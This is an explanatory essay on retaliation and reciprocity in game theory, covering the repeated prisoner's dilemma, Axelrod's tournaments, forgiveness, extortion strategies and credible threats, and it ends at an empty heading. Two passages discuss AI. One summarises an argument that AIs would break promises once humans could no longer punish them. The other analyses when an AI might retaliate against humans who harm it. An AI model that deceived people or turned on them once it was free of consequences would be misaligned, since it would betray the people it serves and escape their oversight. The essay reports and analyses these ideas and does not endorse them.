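# Retaliation and reciprocity in agents without human notions of justice or trust

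## What it would mean to understand retaliation without a sense of justice

Retaliation means making an agent worse off in response to a harm it did. It is a form of reciprocity, in which an agent treats others well or badly depending on how they have acted. People usually explain both with moral ideas, such as that an offender deserves to suffer or that someone who receives a favour owes one in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of the same behaviour by its consequences for the agents involved. This raises the question of whether an agent without those moral ideas, such as an insect or a computer program, could recognise retaliation, predict it or adopt it.

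Suppose two crews set lobster traps in the same bay, and for years neither touches the other's. One night the first crew hauls up the second crew's traps and sells the catch. The next night the second crew does the same in return. In moral terms, the first crew stole and broke an understanding that both had honoured. The second crew felt betrayed, thought the thieves deserved it, and took back what was fair.

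An observer could describe the same two nights without any of those words. Each night, each crew chose whether to empty the other's traps or leave them alone. Emptying them brought in more lobster that night, whatever the other crew did. The second crew's choice on the second night depended on what the first crew had done the night before. If the first crew expects that dependence to continue, it can expect a raid tonight to reduce its catch tomorrow, so it may do better to leave the traps alone. This description leaves out who was in the right, but an observer could still use it to predict, for example, that raids will become more tempting when one boat is about to leave the bay for good.

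### Four meanings of "understand"

The word "understand" can refer to at least four abilities, and whether an agent that has only the second description understands retaliation depends on which one is meant.

The least demanding kind of understanding is acting conditionally. "Empty their traps tonight if they emptied ours last night" is a complete rule, and a few lines of code could follow it without representing the other crew. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, is a rule of this sort. Game theorists are willing to call such behaviour a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts an action as chosen if the agent took it when an alternative was available, whether the disposition behind it came from conscious calculation or from natural, cultural or market selection.

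Predicting that others will retaliate is a separate ability from retaliating. A crew might know that raiding others leads to being raided, just as people know that wasps sting, and yet never retaliate itself. An agent shows this knowledge when it takes only from those who cannot strike back.

An agent may also retaliate for the effects. It compares what others will do if it hits back with what they will do if it doesn't, and hits back because it expects the first to be better. We would expect such an agent to stop once retaliation can no longer change what others do, for example on the last night of the last season, with no other crew watching.

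The most demanding ability is understanding that a wrong is a reason to respond. An agent with this ability would see the raid as a reason to respond because it was a wrong, regardless of what the response would achieve. A storm that smashes the same number of traps gives no such reason, and a crew that hauled up the wrong line in fog gives a weaker one or none. Behaviour in these cases is poor evidence of the ability, because an agent that cares only about effects would also treat them differently. It would not retaliate against a storm, because retaliation does not alter the weather, and it would go easier on the crew in the fog, because an honest mistake is a poor guide to what that crew will do next. The two kinds of agent should behave differently when a response can no longer change anything, or when they have to judge a quarrel in which they have no stake.

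An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. The few lines of code act conditionally without predicting anything. A careful thief is good at prediction but never retaliates. An agent could also learn that others treat wrongs as reasons, and use this to predict their behaviour, without treating wrongs as reasons itself. The answer to the general question may therefore differ for each ability, so the sections below test them separately.

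### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the crews' situation is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was interested in game theory because it might apply to nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners, held in separate cells, to confess and so convict the other.

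Each player can cooperate or defect. Cooperating, by staying silent or leaving the traps alone, helps the other player but lowers one's own payoff. Defecting withholds that help. A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, the "temptation"; two cooperators each receive R, the "reward"; two defectors each receive P, the "punishment"; and a player who cooperates against a defector receives S, the "sucker's payoff". The argument depends only on the order T > R > P > S, not on the moral connotations of the names. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives a common set of numbers, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell below lists the first crew's payoff first.

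| | Second crew cooperates | Second crew defects |
|---|---|---|
| First crew cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First crew defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second crew cooperates, the first crew receives 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second crew defects, the first crew receives 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a strictly dominant move. The second crew faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each receives 1, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

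For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs and can be entirely ignorant of the other's character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a crew that feels sure of the other's promise can earn 5 by breaking its own. The result is also the same if one player moves second, after seeing what the first has done. The second player still does better by defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

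Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The term describes stability and doesn't imply approval of the outcome. If both crews cooperate, either one can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. If both defect, a crew that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

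Retaliation is impossible when both players move once and at the same time, because there is no later move. In repeated play, the same players meet round after round and remember what happened, so a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. A strategy in the repeated game is a complete rule that fixes the player's move after every possible history of play, and it is conditional if the move varies with that history. "Always defect" is a strategy, and "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever" is a conditional strategy. It is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, but the repeated game has many other equilibria, including some in which both players cooperate.

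Writers on the repeated game usually also require that R be at least half of T + S. With the numbers above, R is 3 and half of T + S is 2.5, so the crews do better by leaving each other's traps alone every night than by taking turns raiding.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9 and 6 at δ = 0.5. Adding payoffs this way requires their sizes to be meaningful, whereas the argument for defecting in a single play needed only their order. Retaliation can take away only future payoffs, so it does little to deter an agent whose δ is close to zero. δ can also stand for the probability of another round, with almost no change to the mathematics. Under either interpretation, there is no round that the players know to be the last. If they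 knew in advance which round was last, both would defect in it because neither could retaliate afterward. Nothing done in the round before could then change the last one, so both would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What the payoffs record

Unselfish players can face the dilemma too, because the payoffs represent everything a player cares about, including the welfare of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to name a city. It will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does more for the children she wants to feed by naming her own city. But when both do this, both groups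 of children get less than if each saint had named the other's city. If the saints cared equally about both cities, their payoffs would be different and they would be playing another game.

Many game theorists go further and separate payoffs from psychology entirely. Following the economist Paul Samuelson, they define an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, so that the theory can cover a bee or a firm as readily as a person. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) argues that choices cannot define the payoffs in a game, and that it is misleading to suppose that an experiment could infer the payoffs from players' choices. This objection matters to anyone who wants to measure the goals of a bee or a program. But the argument for defection requires only that an agent rank the outcomes, however it came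 by that ranking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, separated payoffs from sympathy as completely as possible in his September 2008 essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. He objected that the usual story requires readers to pretend to be selfish, which they cannot do. Most people feel some sympathy for the betrayed accomplice, so they do not really prefer betraying a partner to mutual silence. He therefore looked for a case in which human readers would want to defect and would not feel guilty about it.

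In the essay, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension. This agent values only the number of paperclips in its own universe and would use the substance to make more. The two have never met before and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

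| | Paperclip maximiser cooperates | Paperclip maximiser seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans seize | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by seizing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual seizure. The dilemma is defined by comparisons among each player's own payoffs, so nobody has to decide how many paperclips a life is worth. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the paperclip maximiser feels no pleasure when it gains and no sense of betrayal when humans cheat it. The conflict remains, and so does the shared interest in avoiding mutual seizure. The essay ends by asking what the reader would do, without giving an answer.

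The essay's two players meet only once, so neither can retaliate. Suppose instead that the substance became available every year. Humans could then answer a seizure in one year with a seizure in the next, and a paperclip maximiser that went back to cooperating would get no paperclips that year instead of two. It values only paperclips, so it would count this as a loss even if it didn't think of the humans as wronged or of their seizure as a penalty. Whether the prospect of this loss would stop it from seizing the substance depends on how heavily it weighs later paperclips against present ones.

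### Retaliation, revenge and deterrence

Everyday speech mixes up retaliation, revenge and deterrence. Retaliation is harming another agent in response to a harm, whatever the motive. Revenge is retaliation that an agent wants for its own sake, because it feels that the other deserves it. Deterrence occurs when the expectation of retaliation makes a harm less likely. If the second crew raids in the dark and the first crew blames seals, the second crew has retaliated, and perhaps taken revenge, but it has not deterred the first crew. If the first crew never raids because it expects a raid in return, it has been deterred although nobody has retaliated. A crew that wants revenge may also deter its neighbours very well without intending to.

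Promises allow a similar separation of motive from effect. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats human honour as an emotion that natural selection hit upon because keeping one's word benefits people who will deal with each other again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a different kind of mind could keep its word when that was useful without having any such emotion. They also expect it to stop keeping its word once the other party could no longer punish it for breaking it. These minds do not yet exist, and the evidence offered comes from human history. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples who had lost the strength to resist, though the two note that in some other cases a European faction mostly kept the deal. The Europeans who broke those treaties had ideas of justice and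 honour, but these did not reliably restrain them once they had no reprisal to fear.

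## How answering in kind sustains cooperation

The threat of retaliation restrains an agent only if it expects to lose more from the retaliation than it gains from the harm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs and the discount factor determine both amounts, so anyone can calculate when retaliation deters.

### How much the future has to count

The harshest retaliation never ends. Suppose the second crew leaves the first crew's traps alone until the first crew raids, and then raids every night for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. If the first crew never raids, it earns 3 every night, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it raids tonight, it earns 5 once. From tomorrow it faces a crew that always defects, and the best it can do is to defect too and earn 1 a night. It therefore does at least as well by leaving the traps alone when

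R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A raid gains 2 tonight and loses 2 on every later night. At δ = 1/2, the discounted later losses are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, which equals the gain. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both crews use the grim trigger and δ is at least 1/2. If δ is the chance of another night, the crews need at least an even chance of meeting again.

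Tit for tat is milder than the grim trigger. A player who has defected can end the retaliation by cooperating once while the other player defects, receiving S for that round. A crew can therefore raid one night, accept a raid the next, and then raid again. Because tit for tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last one, the opponent needs to compare only three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating. Always defecting brings 5 and then 1 each night after that, as it does against the grim trigger, so it beats cooperating only if δ is below 1/2. Alternating brings 5 and then 0 in each pair of nights, where cooperating would bring 3 and 3. Cooperating does at least as well as alternating when R + δR ≥ T + δS, which gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

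When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, permanent retaliation deters defection but tit for tat doesn't. The table gives the total payoff from each course of action when δ = 0.6.

| | Against the grim trigger | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.56 | 7.81 |

Both thresholds assume that the retaliation really would follow, which is a separate question.

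### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds show which strategies can sustain cooperation, but not how well a strategy would do against unfamiliar ones. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. His first tournament drew 14 entries, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Each program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, had the highest average score.

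*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat won again in the second tournament, where the 62 entrants could design their programs in light of the first result. Unlike in the first tournament, they did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round.

The programs from the second tournament, which survive as short Fortran functions, had very little information. At each turn, a function received the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, the two scores so far and a random number. It returned 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Rapoport's entry has a single working line, which copies the opponent's last move. A program could not have distinguished an insult from an accident, because none of its inputs carried that information.

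Tit for tat won even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only after its opponent has, so it can never receive the temptation payoff more often than the opponent does. Its average score was high because so many opponents ended up cooperating with it, which earned it 3 points a round. Axelrod concluded that a successful program should be "nice", by which he meant only that it is never the first to defect. It should also be provocable, so that opponents don't gain by defecting against it, and forgiving, so that one defection doesn't lead to endless retaliation. He advised against trying to outscore the opponent, and thought simplicity helped because opponents could then detect that cooperating was in their interest.

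Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton extended the argument to living things in a 1981 paper in *Science*, where they argued that an organism needs no brain to use a conditional strategy. A bacterium responds to the chemicals around it, which its neighbours' behaviour can change, and its descendants can inherit its way of responding. If one way of responding leaves more descendants than another, natural selection can favour it without any bacterium comparing payoffs. The argument requires that the same individuals are likely to meet again and that the response falls mainly on the individual that provoked it. It shows that reciprocity is possible without a brain, but not how often it occurs.

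### Success depends on the opponents

No strategy is best against every opponent, so the tournaments don't prove that tit for tat is the best way to play. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time, while the best reply to tit for tat, when δ is above 2/3, is to cooperate every time. Here are the total payoffs to the strategy in each row when δ = 0.9.

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
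|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores slightly less than they do because it loses a point in the opening round of each match. If a share x of the opponents use tit for tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x) and a defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x), so tit for tat does better once x exceeds 1/17. A small group of reciprocators can therefore outscore defectors if its members meet each other often enough.

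The programs in Axelrod's tournaments were unusually cooperative. For the second tournament, many people who had read about the first wrote programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues reran that tournament, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. A different set of programs could have produced a different winner. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that many of the second-round programs would have done substantially better than tit for tat against the first-round entries. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would also have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, but other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate, and it finished well behind tit for tat.

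Knight and colleagues restored the surviving Fortran code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times to average out the effect of random numbers in some programs. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which mostly plays tit for tat but has ways to end cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so with different random numbers it could have won the original tournament and become the famous one. When they added four newer strategies, tit for tat still won about three quarters of the possible tournaments. When they added all 209, it dropped out of the leading group, and Borufsen's program, in 16th place, was the best of the original entries. Automated training had produced most of the strategies near the top, and they appeared to gain by exploiting weaker opponents.

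Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran a broader test in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, with 45,600 tournaments whose fields were drawn at random from 195 strategies and whose match lengths and error rates varied. No strategy did well under all conditions. As Axelrod advised, successful strategies answered both cooperation and defection in kind, and being nice helped when matches were long or free of errors. Contrary to his advice, strategies gained from being clever and a little envious, and they did best when their rate of cooperation matched that of the field. These results don't affect the threshold calculations, which concern a player facing one known strategy, but they weaken the case for tit for tat when an agent has no idea whom it will meet.

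### What a few mistakes do

In Axelrod's tournaments a program always made the move it had chosen. Real agents make mistakes, and tit for tat handles them badly. Suppose both crews use it, and one foggy night the first crew hauls up the second crew's traps by mistake. The next night the second crew raids in return, while the first crew, which wasn't raided the night before, leaves the second crew's traps alone. The night after that, they swap roles, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake.

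That next mistake might be a raid on a night when the crew should have held back, which leaves both crews raiding every night. Or it might be a missed raid, which restores the peace. The two are equally likely. Once both crews raid every night, a single mistake sets them alternating again, just as a single mistake does in peacetime. Every spell of peace or of mutual raiding therefore ends in alternation, and alternation leads to each of them half the time. Spells of all three kinds last equally long on average, because mistakes come at the same rate throughout. In the long run the crews spend half their time alternating, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual raiding. Alternation pays each crew an average of 2.5 a night, so its long-run average is

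(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25.

Two crews that decided by tossing a coin would earn the same. Greater care does not raise this long-run figure, because it lengthens the feuds as well as the peaceful spells.

Reruns by Knight and colleagues show the effect among a mix of programs. When they flipped 1% of moves at random, tit for tat lost first place and overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has rules for breaking out of feuds, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have included some protection against errors if they had expected any.

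### Forgiveness as error correction

Generous tit for tat ends accidental feuds by overlooking some defections. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. A higher g ends these feuds sooner but also makes deliberate defection more profitable. The sensible choice is the largest g that still gives an opponent no reason to defect on purpose.

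Suppose the players count future rounds almost as heavily as the present one, so that they care about average payoffs. An opponent who always defects meets cooperation with probability g and so averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no more than R as long as g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. An opponent who alternates collects T when it defects. When it then cooperates, it gets R if the player forgives and S otherwise. Alternating does not pay if

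T + gR + (1 − g)S ≤ 2R,

which rearranges to g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3. Both conditions must hold, so the forgiveness rate is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

Against a player who forgives a third of defections, an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, the same as one who always cooperates. If the player forgave more often, alternating would earn more than cooperating. When two players who forgive at this rate meet, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If each makes the wrong move 1% of the time, they average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

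The safe rate of forgiveness depends on the payoffs and on how much the players discount the future. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, a player could safely overlook two thirds of defections. With that payoff at 5, it could overlook only about 26% at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, and none at δ = 2/3, because even tit for tat barely deters defection at that value. People's forgiveness usually depends on things like remorse or affection for the offender, but none of these affects g. A player using the formula forgives a ruthless opponent exactly as often as a clumsy one. It doesn't need mercy to forgive at this rate, because retaliating every time would lower its payoff when some defections are accidents.

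Win-stay, lose-shift corrects errors without randomness. A player repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches if it earned S or P. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The defector earned 5 (T), so it defects again. The other earned 0 (S), so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1 (P), both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. A player needs to know only its own last move and whether the result was good or bad, so it could follow the rule without knowing that another player exists.

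A player using this rule returns to cooperation after a shared round of defection, which can look like a reconciliation after a quarrel, but it is just as ready to profit from its own mistakes. If it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. It also does badly against a player who always defects, because it keeps switching back to cooperation and averages only 0.5 per round.

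With Axelrod's payoffs, the rule is also a weak deterrent. An opponent who always defects against it alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With any discounting, the defector does better than a cooperator because the 5 comes first. If T were 4 instead of 5, the rule would deter constant defection whenever δ was at least 1/2. So, depending on the payoffs, a strategy can be very good at ending feuds and still protect poorly against exploitation.

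### Retaliation can enforce a bad bargain

Retaliation has protected equal shares so far only because the examples began with them. Suppose instead that the lobster crews leave each other alone on odd nights, but on even nights the first crew empties the second crew's traps and the second crew does nothing about it. The first crew averages 4 a night and the second 1.5. If either crew departs from this pattern, both raid every night from then on.

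When δ = 0.9, the arrangement is an equilibrium because neither crew can gain by departing from it. The second crew is most tempted on a peaceful night, when a surprise raid would bring 5 and then 1 every night after, worth 14 in total, compared with about 15.8 for keeping to the pattern. On a night when it is due to lose its catch, keeping to the pattern is worth about 14.2, while fighting back is worth 10. The threat of retaliation sustains this arrangement, as it did the equal truce.

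Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least P, the payoff from mutual defection, by defecting every round. Under the theorem, if some pattern of play would give both players more than P on average, and they care enough about the future, an equilibrium exists with those average payoffs. Those payoffs can be equal, or they can leave one player barely better off than under mutual defection. Patient players therefore have many possible agreements, and the theorem does not determine which one they reach.

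Under the pattern with the tribute, the second crew breaks the rule by defending itself. An observer who knows only that the first crew punishes departures from the rule cannot tell whether the rule is fair.

### Extortion

In the tribute example, both crews have to follow the pattern, but the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) found that one player can impose an unequal division by its own choice of strategy. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, they considered strategies that depend only on the result of the previous round. Such a strategy sets a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results. Apart from its opening move, every strategy below fits this form.

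| Chance of cooperating after earning | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

Press and Dyson showed that if a player picks its four probabilities in the right proportions, the two long-run average scores must satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. An extorter picks them so that

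(extorter's score − P) = χ × (other's score − P).

The extortion factor χ is the number of points above P that the extorter gets for each point above P that the other player gets. In the last row of the table, χ is 3.

The result is easiest to check against an opponent who always cooperates. The extorter then earns either 3, by cooperating, or 5, by defecting. After earning 3 it defects with probability 2/13, and after earning 5 it returns to cooperation with probability 7/26. Let c be the share of rounds in which it cooperates. In the long run it must switch in each direction equally often, so c × 2/13 = (1 − c) × 7/26, and c = 7/11. Its average is

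(7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 5) = 41/11, or about 3.73.

The opponent earns 3 in seven out of every eleven rounds and 0 in the other four, an average of about 1.91. Mutual defection would give each player 1. The extorter averages 2.73 more than that, three times the opponent's gain of 0.91.

The opponent cannot earn more than 1.91 while the extorter keeps to this strategy. If the opponent cooperates less, both scores fall. If it always defects, the extorter ends up always defecting too, and each earns 1. Tit for tat also earns 1, because it makes the two long-run scores equal, and the extorter's equation allows equal scores only at 1. An agent that answers every defection in kind therefore earns about half of what it would have earned by always cooperating.

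Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies. Press and Dyson recover it as a special case with χ set to 1, which makes both players' gains equal. The same mathematics applies whether χ is 1 or 3. The opponent's payoff depends on its own behaviour in both cases, and χ determines how the players share the gains.

The same method lets a player fix the other's score, but not its own, at any value from 1 to 3. For example, a player can cooperate with probability 4/5 after mutual cooperation, 2/5 after a round in which only one of them defected, and 1/5 after mutual defection. The opponent will then average 2 whatever it does.

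How well extortion works depends on what the opponent understands. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, without considering how the extorter might respond. With χ = 5, every run they show ended with the extorter at its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59. An opponent that can predict the extorter may do better to refuse and accept a lower score for a while, if it expects the extorter to lower χ once its gains fall. It can refuse solely because it expects higher payoffs later, without any feeling of unfairness. If the extorter has permanently fixed its strategy, refusing only lowers the opponent's score.

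Two extorters also earn only 1 each when they meet, because each one's equation gives it the larger share of any gain, and since both can't have the larger share, neither gains. This helps to explain why Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies of this family usually do poorly in tournaments, where a program must score against many different opponents. Extorters can still get a foothold in evolving populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that they can displace unconditional defectors by chance, since the two earn the same against each other.

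Experiments with people disagree on whether extortion or generosity earns more. In one by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that the earlier participants may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, people's resistance may partly reflect how long it takes to discover what an extorter rewards, and a low rate of cooperation does not by itself show that they were refusing an unfair share.

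## Why an agent would hit back, and why it would follow through

Every retaliating strategy described so far was set in advance. Rapoport wrote the line of code that copies the opponent's last move, and the lobster crews raid in return because the rules of the example make them. An agent without such a rule would need a reason to hit back. It would then face another difficulty, because hitting back usually means giving something up, and the harm has already happened by the time the agent has to decide.

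### From a punch to a reason for punching back

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for designing benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) explored why an agent would hit back by imagining that someone punches an AI in the nose. In a human, adrenaline rises and the hands form fists before any thought occurs. A young AI would have no such reflexes. It would turn its attention to an unexpected bad event and have to infer everything else.

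An agent that has been punched would first have to realise that it could be punched again. This gives it a reason to prevent the next punch, but the obvious way to do that is to stand somewhere else, as one would after a branch fell from a tree.

Next, the AI would have to infer that the punch was intended. Yudkowsky lists a chain of causes that runs from the attacker's unknown motive, through the decision to punch and the path of the fist, to the damage. A naive AI picks out the one cause it controls directly, the position of its own nose. An AI that models the attacker as pursuing a goal sees that moving won't help, because the fist will follow. It could instead block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive. Punching back is still far from obvious, since on its face it only damages a human, which the AI has no reason to want. The young AI in the essay instead asks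 whether the punch was necessary for some reason, learns that it wasn't, and asks the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

The AI would also have to work out that it was the target. Suppose an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 GB of memory to model congestion, and a technophobe who hates it pulls out 1 GB. The AI can tell that the loss interferes with its work, but it can't easily tell that the attacker meant to hurt "the AI" rather than its memory or the city's traffic. Humans treat the self as a single thing that others can attack, but a program might represent itself only as a collection of useful parts.

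To understand hostility, the AI would then need the idea that two agents can have opposed goals, so that an attacker wants to obstruct whatever the AI is trying to do. Yudkowsky suggests that it could get this idea from chess and other zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The analogy is close enough for most dealings between enemies, though even bitter enemies share some aims, such as avoiding nuclear war.

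The last inference is that hitting back changes what others will do later. On this account, knowing about tit for tat is enough to suggest punching back but not to justify it. Punching back is justified because people are less likely to hit someone they think will hit back. This holds only for attackers who take retaliation into account, so the AI would also have to know that people do.

The inferences about being the target and about opposed goals seem less necessary than the rest. A thief who pulls out the memory to sell it has nothing against the AI, but a penalty could deter him as effectively as it deters the technophobe, and perhaps more so, because he will give up once theft is no longer profitable. The AI needs to know whether its response would change what he does next. His feelings matter only as evidence of how large the penalty must be to do that. An agent can also learn to retaliate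 without any of these inferences, as some programs do by trial and error.

Even an AI that completed the chain of reasoning might be wrong to act on it. Onlookers who accept that a human may punch back could want to destroy an AI that did the same. An AI that understood game theory but not this double standard would underestimate the danger of retaliating. Yudkowsky would give the AI a standing rule against attacking humans. He suggests that one of its programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter just as well without provoking the onlookers.

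He also concedes that an AI is unlikely to start from nothing, since it would have read archives of human writing with thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. A fairly stupid AI could retrieve that answer, but it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker or burst into tears, because it would be copying a response without knowing its purpose. Large language models learn from such archives, so the blank slate describes them poorly. The chain of inference is still a fair list of what an agent would need to know to judge when punching back will work.

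### Retaliation as logic or as instinct

An AI that concludes that retaliating serves its goals could redo the reasoning each time or turn the conclusion into a reflex. Yudkowsky argues for keeping the reasoning, which he calls a retaliation logic, over the reflex, which he calls a retaliation instinct.

He argues that humans have the instinct for reasons that don't apply to software. It evolved long before general intelligence, and genes cannot store an argument about other people's expectations. Human neurons also fire only about 200 times a second, which leaves little time to reason during a fight. The AI he had in mind would run at two billion steps a second, so it could retrace an argument it had already checked in almost no time. A reflex might make it 0.01% or 1% faster, but would also make it retaliate in some situations where reasoning would have led it not to, which would set back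 its other goals. An AI that judged the reflex by its present goals would therefore reject it.

He wanted to answer people who think that if a human behaviour is useful, an AI would come to want it for its own sake. The AI he describes might retaliate, but it would have no desire for revenge. He adds that he would not want a benevolent AI to retaliate against humans at all.

The argument assumes an AI that can inspect both its goals and its habits, and whose goals are separate from its habits. This may not be true of a trained program, whose goals may be impossible to distinguish from its habits. A more general weakness is that the argument treats every case where the instinct would retaliate and the logic would not as a pure loss. In some of those cases, the expectation of retaliation could have prevented the attack, even though retaliating afterward achieves nothing.

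### A threat that the agent would rather not carry out

Suppose A can take 4 from B, and B can then spend 1 to make A lose 6. They meet only once, and nobody else will find out what they did.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A takes and B lets it pass | 4 | −4 |
| A takes and B hits back | −2 | −5 |

Once A has taken the 4, B ends with −4 if it lets the theft pass and −5 if it hits back, so a forward-looking B lets it pass. A foresees this and takes the 4. B would have done better if A had expected it to hit back, because A would then have left B alone and ended with 0 rather than take the 4 and end with −2.

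B could announce beforehand that it will hit back. If A believes this and stays away, the result is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. B loses nothing by planning to hit back as long as A never takes anything. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that B would not carry out. Game theorists exclude such cases by also requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement in 1965 and called it subgame perfection, according to Econlib, an online library of economics. In this game, only the outcome in which A takes and B does not hit back meets this requirement.

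B can deter A without being certain to retaliate. If A thinks B will hit back with probability p, taking is worth 4 − 6p to A, which is negative once p exceeds 2/3. A B known to lose its temper and hit back three times out of four is therefore safer from A than one known to always stay calm.

### What a future adds

B has more reason to hit back if the two will meet again. Suppose that hitting back once lowers the chance of an attack by q in every later round. Each later round is then worth 4q more to B on average, and the discounted total is 4q(δ + δ² + …) = 4qδ/(1 − δ). Hitting back costs 1, so it pays when

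1 < q·4·δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 36q, so B should hit back if this makes later attacks even 3 percentage points less likely. At δ = 0.5, the drop has to be more than 25 points. Below δ = 0.2, B does worse by hitting back, even if one blow would end the attacks for good. If the effect lasted only one round, B would need a drop of about 28 points at δ = 0.9, rather than 3.

The inequality is a simple rule for when to retaliate. The 4 is B's loss from a later attack, so B's past loss plays no part. The harm to A matters only through its effect on q. A double standard among onlookers would add a further loss to the left side. If hitting back lowered the chance of attack by 20 percentage points at δ = 0.9, the benefit would be 7.2, and B should not hit back if it would lose more than 6.2 from the onlookers' reaction.

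The hard part is estimating q. A changes its behaviour only if the blow changes what A expects from B. If A already knows exactly how B decides, it learns nothing about B from the blow, and q can be zero.

### Reputation and the chain store

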